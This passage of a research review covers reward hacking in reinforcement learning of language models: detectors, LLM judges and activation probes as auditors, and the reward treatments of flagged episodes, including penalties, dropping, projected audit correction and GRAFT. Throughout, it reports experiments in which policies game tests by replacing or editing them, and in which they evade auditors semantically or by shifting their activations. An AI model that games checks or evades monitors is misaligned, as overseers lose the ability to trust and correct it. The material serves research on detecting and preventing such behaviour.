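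Comparing conversations helped detectors most when hacks were rare. They named hacks more accurately when 90% of the conversations in a batch were honest than when 25% were. An auditor that compares attempts this way will probably do worse as a hack spreads to most attempts.

An auditor can also look for changes over a whole training run. Testing this method requires knowing when hacking began, which is usually impossible to establish. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a testbed called CHERRL that makes it possible. One judge scores each answer against a list of criteria. A second judge checks for a planted feature, such as self-praise or a particular word, and adds 0.5 to the reward when the feature is present. The policy trains on the total, while the researchers track the first judge's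 score separately.

They date the start of hacking to the first step at which two measures both pass their thresholds: the gap between the total and the first judge's score, and the share of high-scoring answers with the planted feature. Because the thresholds are arbitrary, they try 12 pairs and use the most common result. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model began hacking in six of eight runs, as early as step 68 and as late as step 478.

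Hacking tended to begin earlier when the feature had accompanied good answers at the start of training. It began at steps 68 and 116 in the two runs where the feature was slightly more common in successful answers than in others, and at steps 460 and 478 in the two where it was clearly less common. This makes early detection harder, because the hacks that spread first initially look most like good work. In all but one of the six runs, use of the feature rose by at least 40% within 100 steps of the start.

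Wang, Hao and colleagues then gave the training logs to a language-model agent and asked it to find when hacking began. The agent could run calculations on the logs and see each answer with its prompt, training step and total reward, but it couldn't see the first judge's separate score. The researchers can use the testbed to check the agent's answer against their own date for the start of hacking. An auditor who reads logs can notice a feature spreading even when no single answer looks suspicious.

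### What the labels teach a detector

A trained detector learns whatever distinguishes the two sets of labelled examples, which may not be what its designers intended. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) finds that signs of hacking often appear in a model's activations before its output. But as Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *HACKTRACE*, the labels in that study record whether a response came from a hacking model or a control model. A detector trained on them could learn to recognise the model instead of the hack.

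Jiang and colleagues study a related problem in coding. If an agent deletes a failing test but another test still fails, the shortcut earns no reward, so a label based on success counts the episode as harmless. The researchers labelled 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B in two ways. The first label applies to any attempt that includes a shortcut, such as editing the tests or hard-coding their answers. The second applies only if the attempt also passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones.

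When the agent could edit the tests, detectors trained on successful exploits recognised successful exploits with an AUC between 0.882 and 0.987. For attempted shortcuts in general, their AUC was between 0.133 and 0.650. A value below 0.5 means the detector usually rated shortcuts as less suspicious than honest work, presumably because so many failed shortcuts were labelled harmless in its training data. Detectors trained on attempts scored between 0.962 and 0.998. The difference was much smaller when the agent could not edit the tests.

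An auditor that only decides whether to withhold a reward can ignore failed shortcuts, because they earned no reward. But they may show that a policy has started searching for a loophole before it finds one, and an auditor that examines only highly rewarded episodes will miss them.

The labels seem reliable. GPT-5.4 assigned most of them after seeing the code, the changes to the tests and the results of running them. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed on 95.9% of about 107,000 attempts, and a human review with help from a language model agreed on 97.0% of 305. Detecting the shortcuts may be unusually easy, though, because 98.2% of those in the editable setting changed the tests, which a simple file comparison can reveal. *RH-Detect* (2026) brings together eleven public datasets to check whether detectors perform equally well on hacks from different sources.

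### The base-rate problem

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if hacks are rare enough. Suppose 10,000 episodes earn full reward and 1% of them are hacks. A detector with 80% recall finds 80 of the 100 hacks. If it also flags 1% of the 9,900 honest episodes, that adds 99 false alarms, so only 80 of its 179 flags (45%) are correct. The table repeats the calculation for other shares of hacks.

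| Share of hacks | Hacks flagged | Honest episodes flagged | Flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 | 100 | 7% |
| 1% | 80 | 99 | 45% |
| 10% | 800 | 90 | 90% |

Flags are therefore least reliable early in training, when stopping a hack would be most useful. Most benchmarks don't reveal this problem because they contain so many hacks. Hacks make up about half of the conversations that Deshpande and colleagues used and about a fifth of the test data in *HACKTRACE*.

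A false-alarm rate of 1% is also hard to achieve. In Deshpande and colleagues' study, the three best detectors unanimously flagged 3.5% of the honest conversations. At that rate, 9,900 honest episodes would produce about 350 false alarms, so even if a detector found all 100 hacks, only 22% of the episodes it flagged would be hacks. For a detector based on distance from the starting model, the false-alarm rate may also rise during training as the policy learns honest methods that the starting model never used.

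One remedy is to send flagged episodes to a second, more expensive check. If that check has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first check's, it confirms 64 of the 80 real hacks and only about one of the 99 false alarms. Nearly all the remaining flags are then real hacks, but the two checks together miss 36 of the 100 hacks. If both checks tend to flag the same honest episodes, the second removes fewer false alarms.

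The total number of flags can be informative even when individual flags are not. With no hacks, the detector would flag about 100 of the 10,000 episodes, and chance would rarely move that number by more than 20 or 30. A rise to 179 is therefore strong evidence that the policy's behaviour has changed. A genuine improvement could cause the same rise, so the auditor still has to examine some of the flagged episodes to find the cause.

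## What to do with a flagged episode

After an auditor flags an episode, the developer can reduce its reward, penalise it, leave it out of the update, or let it change only part of the model. These options differ in how much harm a false alarm does and how much the policy gains by getting past the auditor.

### Five treatments of one group

Suppose the policy makes four attempts at a problem, the verifier accepts the first two, and the auditor flags the second. The table shows the advantages under each treatment, computed as reward minus group mean.

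| Treatment of the second attempt | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 0, 0 | +0.5, +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 |
| Reward halved | 1, 0.5, 0, 0 | +0.63, +0.13, −0.38, −0.38 |
| Reward set to zero | 1, 0, 0, 0 | +0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 |
| Penalised to −1 | 1, −1, 0, 0 | +1, −1, 0, 0 |
| Dropped | 1, –, 0, 0 | +0.67, –, −0.33, −0.33 |

The first case is that the second attempt really is a hack. If the auditor only halves its reward, the advantage stays positive and training still reinforces the hack. The advantage turns negative when the reward falls below the average of the other three attempts, which is 1/3 here. With a reward of 0, training treats the hack like any other failed attempt, and with a reward of −1, it discourages the hack four times as strongly. If the auditor drops the attempt, training neither reinforces nor discourages the hack.

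On a hard problem, the hack may be the only accepted attempt in its group. Setting its reward to zero, or dropping it, then leaves every advantage at zero, so training doesn't discourage the hack. A penalty of −1 discourages it by giving it an advantage of −0.75, but also gives each of the three wrong answers an advantage of +0.25. Larger penalties make this side effect worse. In the group in the table, a penalty of −3 would give both failed attempts an advantage of +0.5 only because the auditor didn't flag them.

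If the flag is a false alarm and the second attempt is correct, a reward of zero makes training push the policy away from a correct answer as hard as from a wrong one. With the penalty, the correct answer becomes the worst attempt in the group, and the policy learns to avoid whatever made that answer look suspicious. Dropping the attempt loses only one good example.

Even lost examples can matter if there are many of them. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small models on programming problems and let them rewrite their own tests. In one experiment, they capped how many correct attempts could contribute to each update. The lower the cap, the sooner the models started hacking. An auditor that drops many correct attempts could have a similar effect.

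### Why the policy learns to pass the audit

The first attempt in the table may also be a hack, one that the auditor missed. If so, every treatment of the second attempt raises the missed hack's advantage, from +0.5 to +0.67 if the auditor drops the second attempt, to +0.75 if it removes the reward, and to +1 if it applies the penalty.

A penalty also makes the auditor part of the reward function. The policy now trains on

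total reward = verifier's reward − λ × auditor's suspicion

where λ sets the size of the penalty. A hack that the auditor never suspects still earns the full reward, however large λ is. Setting flagged rewards to zero has the same weakness, because it amounts to a new verifier that accepts an attempt only if both the old verifier and the auditor do. The policy can learn to trigger the errors that the two have in common.

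Random misses are much less dangerous, as the unreliable "python" trigger suggested. Suppose an auditor catches a random 90% of hacks and wrongly flags a random 10% of correct attempts, and flagged attempts earn nothing. A hack then earns 0.10 on average. If the policy can solve 35% of the problems honestly, an honest attempt earns more than a hack, at 0.35 × 0.9, or about 0.32. If it can solve only 5%, an honest attempt earns less, at 0.045. If flagged attempts earn −1 instead of nothing, honest attempts earn more even at 5%, averaging 0.04 against −0.8 for a hack.

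In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) make the same kind of calculation for a coding task with a different reward scale. They expect a hack to earn 0.8 and an honest attempt about 1.25 when 10% of the auditor's verdicts are randomly wrong. The calculation no longer applies once the policy can influence which hacks the auditor misses.

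Most studies of penalty size have found that larger penalties suppress hacking better. Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the formula above, using a detector that reads the model's activations. Without a penalty, 82–91% of the attempts that passed the visible tests were hacks. With λ at 2 or 10, that share fell to 1–5%, and honest passes rose from 5–8% of all attempts to 27–32%. Weak penalties did not suppress hacking. If λ is below 1, even a hack that the detector is certain about gets a higher reward than a failed attempt.

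*Countdown-Code* (2026) also reports that larger flat penalties worked better than smaller ones, but its penalties used the true reward or knowledge of whether the model had hacked, so the policy couldn't evade detection. Wong and colleagues found that with imperfect auditors, stronger interventions suppressed more hacking but also taught more evasion.

Dropping flagged episodes keeps the auditor's verdict out of the reward, but it still selects for whatever passes the audit, though less strongly than a penalty does. Suppose two hacks both satisfy the verifier, and the auditor always catches the first and always misses the second. Training reinforces only the second, so it becomes more common relative to the first. Dropping also shrinks the batch. If the auditor removes all but one attempt in a group, the remaining attempt has nothing to be compared with, so its advantage is zero.

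### Discounting by degree of suspicion

A developer can discount each reward according to how suspicious the attempt looks, instead of using a threshold. Wu and Tang's method, Advantage Modification, measures suspicion from the model's activations. They wrote pairs of sentences that differ in whether someone takes a shortcut, and averaged the differences between the resulting activations to get a "shortcut direction". An attempt's score is how far its activations extend in that direction. The method then converts the score to z, the number of standard deviations it is above or below the group's average.

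Attempts with below-average scores keep their reward. For the rest, one version of the method uses

new reward = reward × (1 − α · σ(z))

where σ is the logistic function, which exceeds 0.5 for any positive z. The discount comes before the group comparison, so that the group mean reflects the reduced rewards.

In the main experiments, α is 2, which makes the multiplier negative for every attempt with an above-average shortcut score. At z = 1, it is −0.46. At this setting the method is a penalty, although Wu and Tang call it a discount. Because z compares attempts only within their group, some attempts score above average even when none is a hack. A correct attempt whose score is only slightly above average loses its whole reward. The shortcut score separated hacks from other attempts very well in these experiments, with an AUC of 0.97, but that does not protect correct attempts in groups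 without hacks.

Wu and Tang do not discount below-average attempts, so that the policy has no incentive to suppress its shortcut score, but this removes only part of the incentive. Lowering one attempt's reward lowers the group mean, which raises the advantage of every attempt that was not discounted.

### Projected audit correction

Moya and colleagues proved that an audit needs evidence from outside the reward data. They propose using that evidence to change the direction of the update. Let g be the gradient of the probability that the verifier accepts an output, and h the gradient of the probability of a hack. Ordinary training moves the policy along g. Subtracting a multiple of h from g makes hacks rarer, but it may also make correct answers rarer, because they depend on the same parameters as hacks.

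Projected audit correction avoids this by first removing the part of h that lies along g:

h⊥ = h − (g·h / |g|²) · g

change in the policy = g − λ · h⊥

Here λ sets the strength of the correction. Since h⊥ is at right angles to g, subtracting it doesn't affect how fast acceptance grows at that moment. Every accepted answer is either a hack or correct, so any probability that the correction takes from hacks goes to correct answers.

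For example, let g = (1, 0), h = (0.5, 0.4) and λ = 10. Then h⊥ = (0, 0.4), and the probabilities change at these rates:

| Update | Accepted | Hacks | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: g | +1.0 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Unprojected: g − λh | −4.0 | −3.6 | −0.4 |
| Projected: g − λh⊥ | +1.0 | −1.1 | +2.1 |

The unprojected correction cuts hacks fastest but also loses correct answers.

By Theorem 5.1, the projected update makes hacks rarer and correct answers more common whenever

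λ · |h⊥|² > g·h

In the example, 1.6 exceeds 0.5. The theorem requires that the probabilities change smoothly, that both hacks and correct answers remain possible, and that the audits cover every hack the policy produces. It also assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct answer; otherwise, correct answers can become rarer overall along with hacks.

A guarantee that lasts over a period of training needs one more condition. Let p again be the probability of acceptance and q the hacked share of accepted answers. If |h⊥|²/p stays at or above κq for some fixed positive κ, then at time t

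q(t) ≤ q(0) · e^(−λκt) + D/(4λκ) · (1 − e^(−λκt))

D is an upper bound on how fast ordinary training would raise the log ratio of hacks to correct answers. The first term fades with time, and the second approaches D/(4λκ). For example, if D = 0.4 and λκ = 1, the upper bound on the hacked share approaches 10%. The condition fails if hacks are present but h⊥ is zero, because every change that reduces hacks then also reduces acceptance.

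A developer rarely has labels for every accepted answer, so the method estimates h from a random sample. If each accepted answer has a one-in-four chance of being audited, each hack found counts as four. The estimate is correct on average but noisier than with full auditing, so a single update may still go in the wrong direction.

Moya and colleagues trained Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model, to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a table of rules. The verifier checked only the last two of the 12 output digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was right in those two places and wrong elsewhere, so the model could hack the verifier by copying it. They first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct, hacked and rejected answers, then trained it for 20 rounds of 16 attempts. The results table gives averages on test problems over five runs.

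| Training | Accepted (%) | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| (before reinforcement learning) | 69.5 | 30.5 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 99.4 | 2.2 |
| Projected correction, all accepted answers audited | 98.9 | 97.2 |
| Projected correction, a quarter audited | 99.5 | 95.2 |
| Unprojected correction, all audited | 99.7 | 98.4 |
| Unprojected correction, a quarter audited | 99.5 | 96.1 |

Auditing a quarter of accepted answers took 72 labels per run instead of 293 and lowered accuracy by only two points. The projection sped up learning but did not improve the final result. With full auditing, accuracy after five rounds was 85.0% with the projection and 65.6% without it.

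These results come from favourable conditions. Every audit label was correct, the task was tiny, and the hack was easy to define. Human reviewers or judges would make mistakes, and the theory does not cover systematic ones. The experiment also omits an obvious comparison, setting the reward of each audited hack to zero. When every accepted answer is audited, that is the same as training on the true reward. The experiment therefore shows that a modest number of accurate labels can reverse reward hacking, but not that changing the gradient works better than changing the reward.

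### GRAFT: confining what the policy learns from hacks

Another approach lets the policy learn the hacks that the auditor catches, but stores what it learns in parameters that the developer later deletes. It builds on Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, who introduced a way to confine what a network learns from chosen data to a chosen part of the network. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, adapt it to reward hacking and call the result GRAFT. It works as follows:

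1. The developer freezes the original model and adds two small sets of new neurons to every layer, called the retain adapter and the forget adapter.
2. The policy attempts tasks with both adapters switched on, and the auditor flags some of the attempts.
3. Unflagged attempts update both adapters. Flagged attempts keep their full reward but update only the forget adapter, with double the usual gradient.
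4. Alongside this, the model trains with only the retain adapter on "anchor" tasks, which ideally offer no opportunity to hack.
5. After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter.

In the four-attempt example, GRAFT leaves the flagged attempt out of the group mean, which gives advantages of +0.67, +0.67, −0.33 and −0.33. The flagged attempt's +0.67 changes only the forget adapter, so the retain adapter learns from the same three advantages it would have if the auditor had dropped the attempt. If the flagged attempt counted towards the mean, the other three would get +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, and the retain adapter would mostly learn what to avoid.

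Unlike dropping flagged episodes, using GRAFT lets the policy keep exploiting the hack during training, so training doesn't favor switching to a hack that the auditor misses. Doubling the gradient serves the same purpose, because a flagged attempt updates only half of the new parameters and training would otherwise reinforce it less than an unflagged one.

The main reinforcement learning experiment used Qwen3-8B and the puzzles from *Countdown-Code*, in which the model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model returns both its solution and the test that checks it, so it can cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, removing the rule that each number may appear only once, or changing the problem. The auditor caught every replaced test and nothing else.

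With a penalty on flagged attempts, the policy stopped replacing the test but removed the rule in about 26% of attempts. With GRAFT, it replaced the test in up to 38% of attempts during training. After the researchers deleted the forget adapter, it hacked in only 1.6% of attempts, compared with 4.7% before training. It also solved more puzzles than the starting model, though the paper gives two figures for the gain, 16 and 19 percentage points. When the researchers trained both adapters on every attempt and then deleted one, the policy still hacked in about 22% of attempts, so most of the reduction came from separating the updates.

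In these runs, the hacks that the auditor missed never spread, probably because the policy was already earning full reward from replaced tests, but that can't be the whole explanation. Ward and colleagues also trained a 135-million-parameter model in six toy environments, and in some of them the policy kept producing undetected hacks throughout training. In one, which involved a question about an object's colour, words such as "actually" and "indeed" earned extra reward, and the auditor missed "indeed". Across the six environments, penalising or dropping flagged episodes left policies that hacked almost entirely in undetected ways, while GRAFT removed both detected and undetected hacks.

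Ward and colleagues suggest two further mechanisms, though they consider the evidence for both limited. The forget adapter may already make undetected hacks likely, so those hacks produce smaller updates. It may also absorb most of each update because it already contains features useful for hacking.

The researchers also tested GRAFT without reinforcement learning, by fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on recorded attempts at programming tasks. Half of these attempts were hacks, and a random 20% of the hacks were labeled. When prompted to look for exploits, the GRAFT model hacked in none of 99 tasks, while the untrained model and a model trained on perfectly filtered data each hacked in about 30%. Without that prompt, most methods had hack rates below 5% and GRAFT had no clear advantage. Each method had only one training run.

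The method added parameters equal to about 0.7% of the 8-billion-parameter model, and training usually needed about as many steps as ordinary reinforcement learning. A simple implementation needs extra passes through the model to keep the updates separate, although custom code can avoid most of them. In some toy environments, hacking fell only after the reward had levelled off, so the developer had to keep training. Finding anchor tasks may be harder than supplying the extra compute. Omitting them made no significant difference on the number puzzles, but it reduced performance almost to zero in two toy environments. In the toy experiments, the anchor tasks were the original tasks with a penalty on flagged attempts, so the auditor did have some influence on the reward there.

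GRAFT can't teach a task that the policy never attempts honestly. In one version of a sorting task, the policy copied the unsorted list every time and never learned to sort. A penalty worked slightly better there because it reduced the reward for copying. GRAFT can also store useful skills in the forget adapter and lose them when the developer deletes it. This may be one reason it often performed worse than a penalty on the intended task.

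GRAFT also fails when the detected hacks have too little in common with the undetected ones. In an addition task, the researchers swapped the words the auditor caught with those it missed, and the final policy hacked in about 60% of attempts. When they made the auditor miss detectable hacks at random, GRAFT still led to less hacking than a penalty did at every detection rate down to 10%.

These comparisons somewhat favour GRAFT, because Ward and colleagues chose environments in which penalties fail. The auditors in the reinforcement-learning tests were simple rules, so the results may not carry over to language-model judges. In a variant where only half of the number puzzles allowed hacking, inoculation prompting did equally well. This much simpler method involves telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable, then removing the instruction afterwards.

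### Which episodes people should review

None of these treatments reveals what the auditor missed. In the number puzzles, a developer who saw only the reward and the flags would have chosen a penalty-trained model that appeared free of hacks, but Ward and colleagues found that it hacked in 28% of attempts. Anyone who read 20 randomly chosen attempts would have had a more than 99% chance of seeing at least one hack.

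Human review needs both a targeted share and a random share of episodes. The targeted share is episodes that look suspicious, such as those the auditor flagged or on which two verifiers disagreed. Reviewing these episodes finds the most hacks per hour of work and shows how many flags are false alarms. The random share comes from the accepted episodes that the auditor passed, and only this share can show how many hacks the auditor misses.

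Suppose the verifier accepts 10,000 episodes and the auditor flags 200 of them. Reviewers read 100 of the flagged episodes and a random 200 of the other 9,800:

| | Episodes | Reviewed | Hacks found | Estimated hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 100 | 60 | 120 |
| Not flagged | 9,800 | 200 | 4 | 196 |

Each hack found among the reviewed flagged episodes represents two hacks, and each one found in the random share represents 49. The auditor has therefore caught about 120 of an estimated 316 hacks, or 38%. Reviewers who read only flagged episodes would learn that 60% of the flags were right, but not that the auditor was missing most of the hacks.

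The estimate is rough because four hacks in 200 episodes are compatible with anything from about 50 to 500 missed hacks among the 9,800 unflagged episodes. The auditor's true detection rate could therefore be between about 20% and 70%. Even if the sample contained no hacks, up to about 1.5% of the unflagged episodes could still be hacks.

Moya and colleagues use the same weighting to estimate h, and in both cases every accepted episode must have a known, nonzero chance of review. If reviewers never read short answers, for example, the estimate misses every hack in them. The random share matters more as training continues, because a policy that learns to evade the auditor produces fewer flags, and that drop alone looks like progress.

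A person usually can't finish reviewing a flagged episode before the next update, so the episode has to be handled provisionally. Dropping flagged episodes is a reasonable default when false alarms are common, because each false alarm loses only one training example. Once reviewers confirm a recurring hack, it is better to repair the verifier, so that later hacks of the same kind earn no reward even if the auditor misses them. Reviewers also have blind spots, which a policy could learn to exploit if the reviewers' verdicts feed back into training. Some of the randomly sampled episodes should therefore go to more thorough reviewers whose verdicts never influence the policy.

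## Small-scale experiments on whether audits reduce hacking or hide it

Once an auditor's verdicts affect training, the auditor usually flags fewer episodes over time. Developers hope for this, but it can also happen because the audit has stopped working.

### Three reasons why flags become rarer

When an auditor flags fewer hacks, the policy may have stopped hacking, which is the best case. It may instead have moved to a loophole that the auditor doesn't cover. In Ward and colleagues' number puzzles, for example, a penalised policy stopped replacing the test and removed one of the rules instead. Or the policy may be evading the auditor by using the original loophole in a form the auditor no longer recognises.

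To tell these cases apart, a developer needs held-out checks, which never influence training. Small experiments use three:

- A ground-truth label comes from a program that knows the loophole and tests every output for it.
- Performance with the loophole closed is the policy's score on a version of the task where hacking earns nothing.
- A held-out auditor is a judge or detector that took no part in training.

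| What has happened | Ground-truth label for the known loophole | Performance with the loophole closed | Held-out auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking has stopped | No hacks | Usually rises | Few flags |
| Hacking has moved elsewhere | No hacks | Stays low or falls | Flags the new hack if it recognises it |
| Hacking continues unseen | Many hacks | Stays low or falls | Flags hacks unless it shares the first auditor's blind spots |

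A policy can stop hacking but also stop solving the task, so performance matters even when the labels show no hacks. In *Countdown-Code*, a strict instruction not to change the tests reduced hacking to below 20%, but the share of puzzles the policy really solved fell to zero. Penalties based on an exact label also reduced hacking to below 20%, and those policies kept getting better at the puzzles.

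The same study offers some evidence that penalising hacks on one task reduces hacking on others rather than driving it there. When a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had learned to hack the puzzles, 38% of its solutions that passed the visible tests on HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, were also hacks, compared with 3% for the original model. Penalising hacks on the puzzles lowered this rate to 15%, still well above the original model's. On a second set of programming problems, the penalty lowered the rate from 14% to 3%. A language model that had no role in training judged which solutions were hacks.

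### A testbed where hacking arises on its own

Wong and colleagues studied evasion in 670 training runs with Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. They built three environments where the model learns to hack without being prompted or fine-tuned to do so.

| Task | Reward | Loophole |
|---|---|---|
| Coding: medium and hard programming problems | 3.0 for passing the tests, 0.5 for code that compiles | The program can replace the function that runs the tests |
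| Medical chat: patients' questions, each with a leading suggestion that is wrong half the time | 1.0 for agreeing with a physician's answer, 0.5 for agreeing with a wrong suggestion | Agreeing with the patient |
| Biographies: one paragraph about a famous person | Number of claims (counted double), share of claims that are true, and writing quality | Inventing facts |

They trained the policy with GRPO, using 16 attempts at each of 16 prompts per step. Each run lasted 400 steps (200 for the biographies), and they repeated each experiment with ten random seeds. In coding, an output counted as a hack if it passed its own replacement test but failed the real ones. A run counted as hacked if hacks outnumbered correct answers, or if the share of correct answers fell below half of the original model's.

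One auditor was a judge, the much larger Qwen3 235B, whose prompt described reward hacking in general but not the loophole. The other was a probe, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations, which the researchers trained on unrelated examples of deception. On labelled coding outputs collected in advance, the judge classified 86% correctly and caught 67% of hacks, while the probe classified 76% correctly and caught 51% of hacks. In the simplest design, each flag subtracted 3.0 from the policy's reward, the same amount a correct solution adds.

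### Penalties failed in most coding runs

The policy ended up hacking in all ten coding runs without an auditor, and in most runs with a penalty from either auditor, the judge or the probe. Policies trained against the judge solved slightly more problems than the original model, and those trained against the probe solved slightly fewer. Both did much worse than policies trained with the loophole closed.

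Because the coding environment has ground-truth labels, the researchers could see that the policy was evading the auditors. They distinguish two kinds of evasion. In semantic evasion, the policy writes outputs that the auditor would have misjudged from the start. In representation evasion, which works only against probes, the policy's activations change so that the same text gets a lower suspicion score.

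To measure representation evasion, the researchers scored the same outputs twice, once with the trained policy's activations and once with the original model's. In runs against the probe, the policy's activations gave scores that averaged 0.24 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. This shift appeared only after semantic evasion had made hacking dominant. A developer who examined only the final model would find both kinds of evasion and could not tell which had let hacking spread.

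The policy never had access to the probe, only to the lower rewards. Earlier work had not found representation evasion under ordinary penalties. The shift was strongest at the layer the probe read (layer 22 of 36), weaker at layer 18, and absent at layer 9. A probe on a distant layer might therefore still work as a held-out auditor, although semantic evasion could fool it too.

An automated comparison of outputs linked the judge's misses to how the code was presented rather than what it did. Some presentation features were four to five times as common among hacks in runs with the judge as in runs without it. But each was only weakly correlated with the judge's errors (at most 0.13 in absolute value), so these features account for only a small part of what the judge missed.

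### Accuracy before training and robustness during it

Wong and colleagues simulated auditors by randomly flipping some of the true labels, to separate accuracy from resistance to evasion. Simulated auditors with 70% and 90% accuracy matched or beat real ones of equal or higher accuracy at suppressing hacks and preserving performance. Random errors contain no pattern for the policy to learn, much like the unreliable "python" trigger in Egashira and colleagues' experiments.

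The rewards help to explain why a 90%-accurate auditor can work. A hack earns 3.5 if the auditor misses it and 0.5 if the auditor catches it, because the penalty of 3.0 cancels the reward for passing. On average,

hack = 3.5 − 0.9 × 3.0 = 0.8

By the time hacking usually spreads, the policy solves about 35% of problems honestly, so

honest attempt = 0.5 + 0.35 × 3.0 − 0.1 × 3.0 = 1.25

The last term assumes that the auditor wrongly penalises 10% of all honest attempts, including those that fail. The paper mentions penalties only on correct attempts, and counting only those would give about 1.4. Honest work earns more reward than hacking under either assumption.

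That advantage depends on how hard the problem is. If *s* is the chance of solving it, an honest attempt earns 0.2 + 3*s*, which equals the hack's 0.8 when *s* is 20%, the policy's average success rate at the start of training. On harder problems, hacking earns more reward even against this auditor. Against a 70%-accurate auditor, a hack earns 1.4, while an honest attempt at the 35% success rate earns only 0.65. The simulated 70% auditor still did at least as well as the real ones, but that is a low standard because penalties from the real ones failed in most runs.

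Comparing judges also showed that accuracy on a fixed test is a poor guide to how well a judge works in training. GLM 5.1 was the least accurate of four judges before training, at 85.2%, just below Qwen3 235B at 85.7%. Yet policies trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for Qwen3 235B. More capable judges generally lost less accuracy during training, though four judges are too few to establish a rule. Reasoning before the verdict helped Qwen3 235B but hurt GLM 5.1.

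**Held-out judges.** Evasion of one judge also carried over to others. In the first three runs trained against Qwen3 235B, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%. On the same runs, the accuracy of three judges that the policy had never trained against also fell:

| Judge | Fall in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 34% | 19% to 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 33% | 14% to 51% |
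| GLM 5.1 | 30% | 12% to 48% |

Some of the drop in judge accuracy could come from a change in the mix of outputs. Qwen3 235B caught only 67% of hacks before training, so its accuracy would fall from 86% to 67% if the policy produced only ordinary hacks, even without any evasion. The same change would lower Kimi K2.5's accuracy by only about five points, because it caught 87% of hacks before training.

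A second language model is a weak held-out auditor because it misses many of the same hacks as the first. The panels of judges in Kohli's study had the same weakness. Wong and colleagues suggest that stronger judges or better prompts might reduce the overlap in missed hacks.

The researchers also trained a probe on outputs from three earlier runs in which the policy had learned to hack. When they repeated those runs with the same seeds and penalised what the probe flagged, hacking never spread and the policy's activations did not shift. On seven new seeds, the probe still suppressed hacking, but the activations shifted by 0.32, about as much as in runs against the ordinary probe. The seed mainly sets the order of the training problems, so changing little more than that order was enough for the activations to shift. Repeating a large training run with the same seed just to use such a probe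 would probably cost too much.

This result helps to explain why the team's conclusions became more cautious. In preliminary coding results from December 2025, a penalty from a probe that was about 80% accurate during training stopped hacking in all three runs. The probe had been trained on hacks from the same kind of environment. With a simulated auditor that was 90% accurate, one of three runs still ended in hacking. The later study mostly used probes trained on unrelated data, more than tripled the number of seeds and doubled the length of the coding runs. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, an abstract describing the coding and medical environments, also reports that the best methods matched training without a loophole and did not significantly increase hacking. By November 2026, Wong and colleagues were reporting that no method fully prevented hacking without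 reducing performance somewhat.

A probe's flags can fall even when the policy never hacks. In one coding run, a probe with a low threshold at first flagged about 60% of attempts, all of them false alarms because the policy never learned to hack. The flags then fell almost to zero as the policy's activations shifted. A developer looking at the ground-truth labels would have had no reason to worry, but the probe had become much worse at detecting hacks. When the researchers tested it on a stored set of known hacks, it caught 48% of them using the trained policy's activations, down from 89% using the original model's. Repeating this test during training would show whether a probe can still recognise a hack if one appears later.

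### How strongly the auditor should influence the reward

To study the trade-off between suppressing hacks and teaching evasion, Wong and colleagues measure the auditor's influence as

influence = average size of (penalty / other rewards) over the first 20 steps

For example, suppose the auditor flags 5% of attempts at the start of a coding run. The average penalty is 0.05 × 3.0 = 0.15. If all the code compiles and 20% of it is correct, the other rewards average 0.5 + 0.2 × 3.0 = 1.1, so the auditor's influence is roughly 0.15 / 1.1 = 0.14. Since hacks are very rare in the first 20 steps, this number mostly reflects false alarms.

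The researchers varied the threshold for a flag, the size of the penalty, and whether the penalty was fixed or rose with the suspicion score. Auditors with more influence suppressed hacking better (a correlation of −0.65). With the probe, greater influence also correlated with larger shifts in the activations, but much more weakly (0.24 in absolute value). Small or rare penalties did not stop hacking, and the policy did not need to evade them.

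In the strongest setting, the penalty rose with suspicion and could reach twice the reward for a correct solution. There, 40% of runs collapsed into outputs that made no real attempt at the problem. These outputs contained no hacks and drew almost no flags. Wong and colleagues count this as evasion, and it shows clearly in the performance measure. Across all settings, only 12 of the 670 runs collapsed, two of them for an unrelated reason.

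Dropping the attempts that the probe flagged, instead of penalising them, prevented any shift in the activations, but the policy still learned to hack through semantic evasion. Dropping the attempts that the judge flagged worked no better than penalising them.

Even when the researchers used perfect labels to drop every true hack, four of ten runs still ended in hacking. They count an output as a hack only if it replaces the test and gets the problem wrong. Outputs that replaced the test but also solved the problem stayed in training and earned full reward, so the policy still learned to replace the test. A penalty on true hacks would at least have directly discouraged this. The researchers did not test methods that change the update itself, such as GRAFT or projected audit correction.

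### Easier problems

Making the problems easier reduced hacking with or without an auditor. The original model solved 20% of the standard coding problems and 49% of an equally large, easier set. Without an auditor, the share of runs that ended in hacking fell from 100% on the standard set to 60% on the easier one. Hacking also began about 70 steps later on average, and final performance on the same test problems was about four points higher.

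This is probably because hacks get a smaller advantage on easy problems, as in Lyu and colleagues' runs. The policy then learns more from honest solutions before it finds the loophole. Wong and colleagues extended the runs on the easy set from 400 to 800 steps to check whether easier problems only delayed hacking, and found almost no change.

They recommend easier problems or a curriculum, which sets the order of the training problems, but they tested only the easier problems. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) analysed 325 runs with similar coding loopholes and two sizes of Qwen3 model, and found that a curriculum moving from easy problems to hard ones made hacking worse. This may be because the problems the policy can't solve then come all together, when a hack is its best way to earn a reward.

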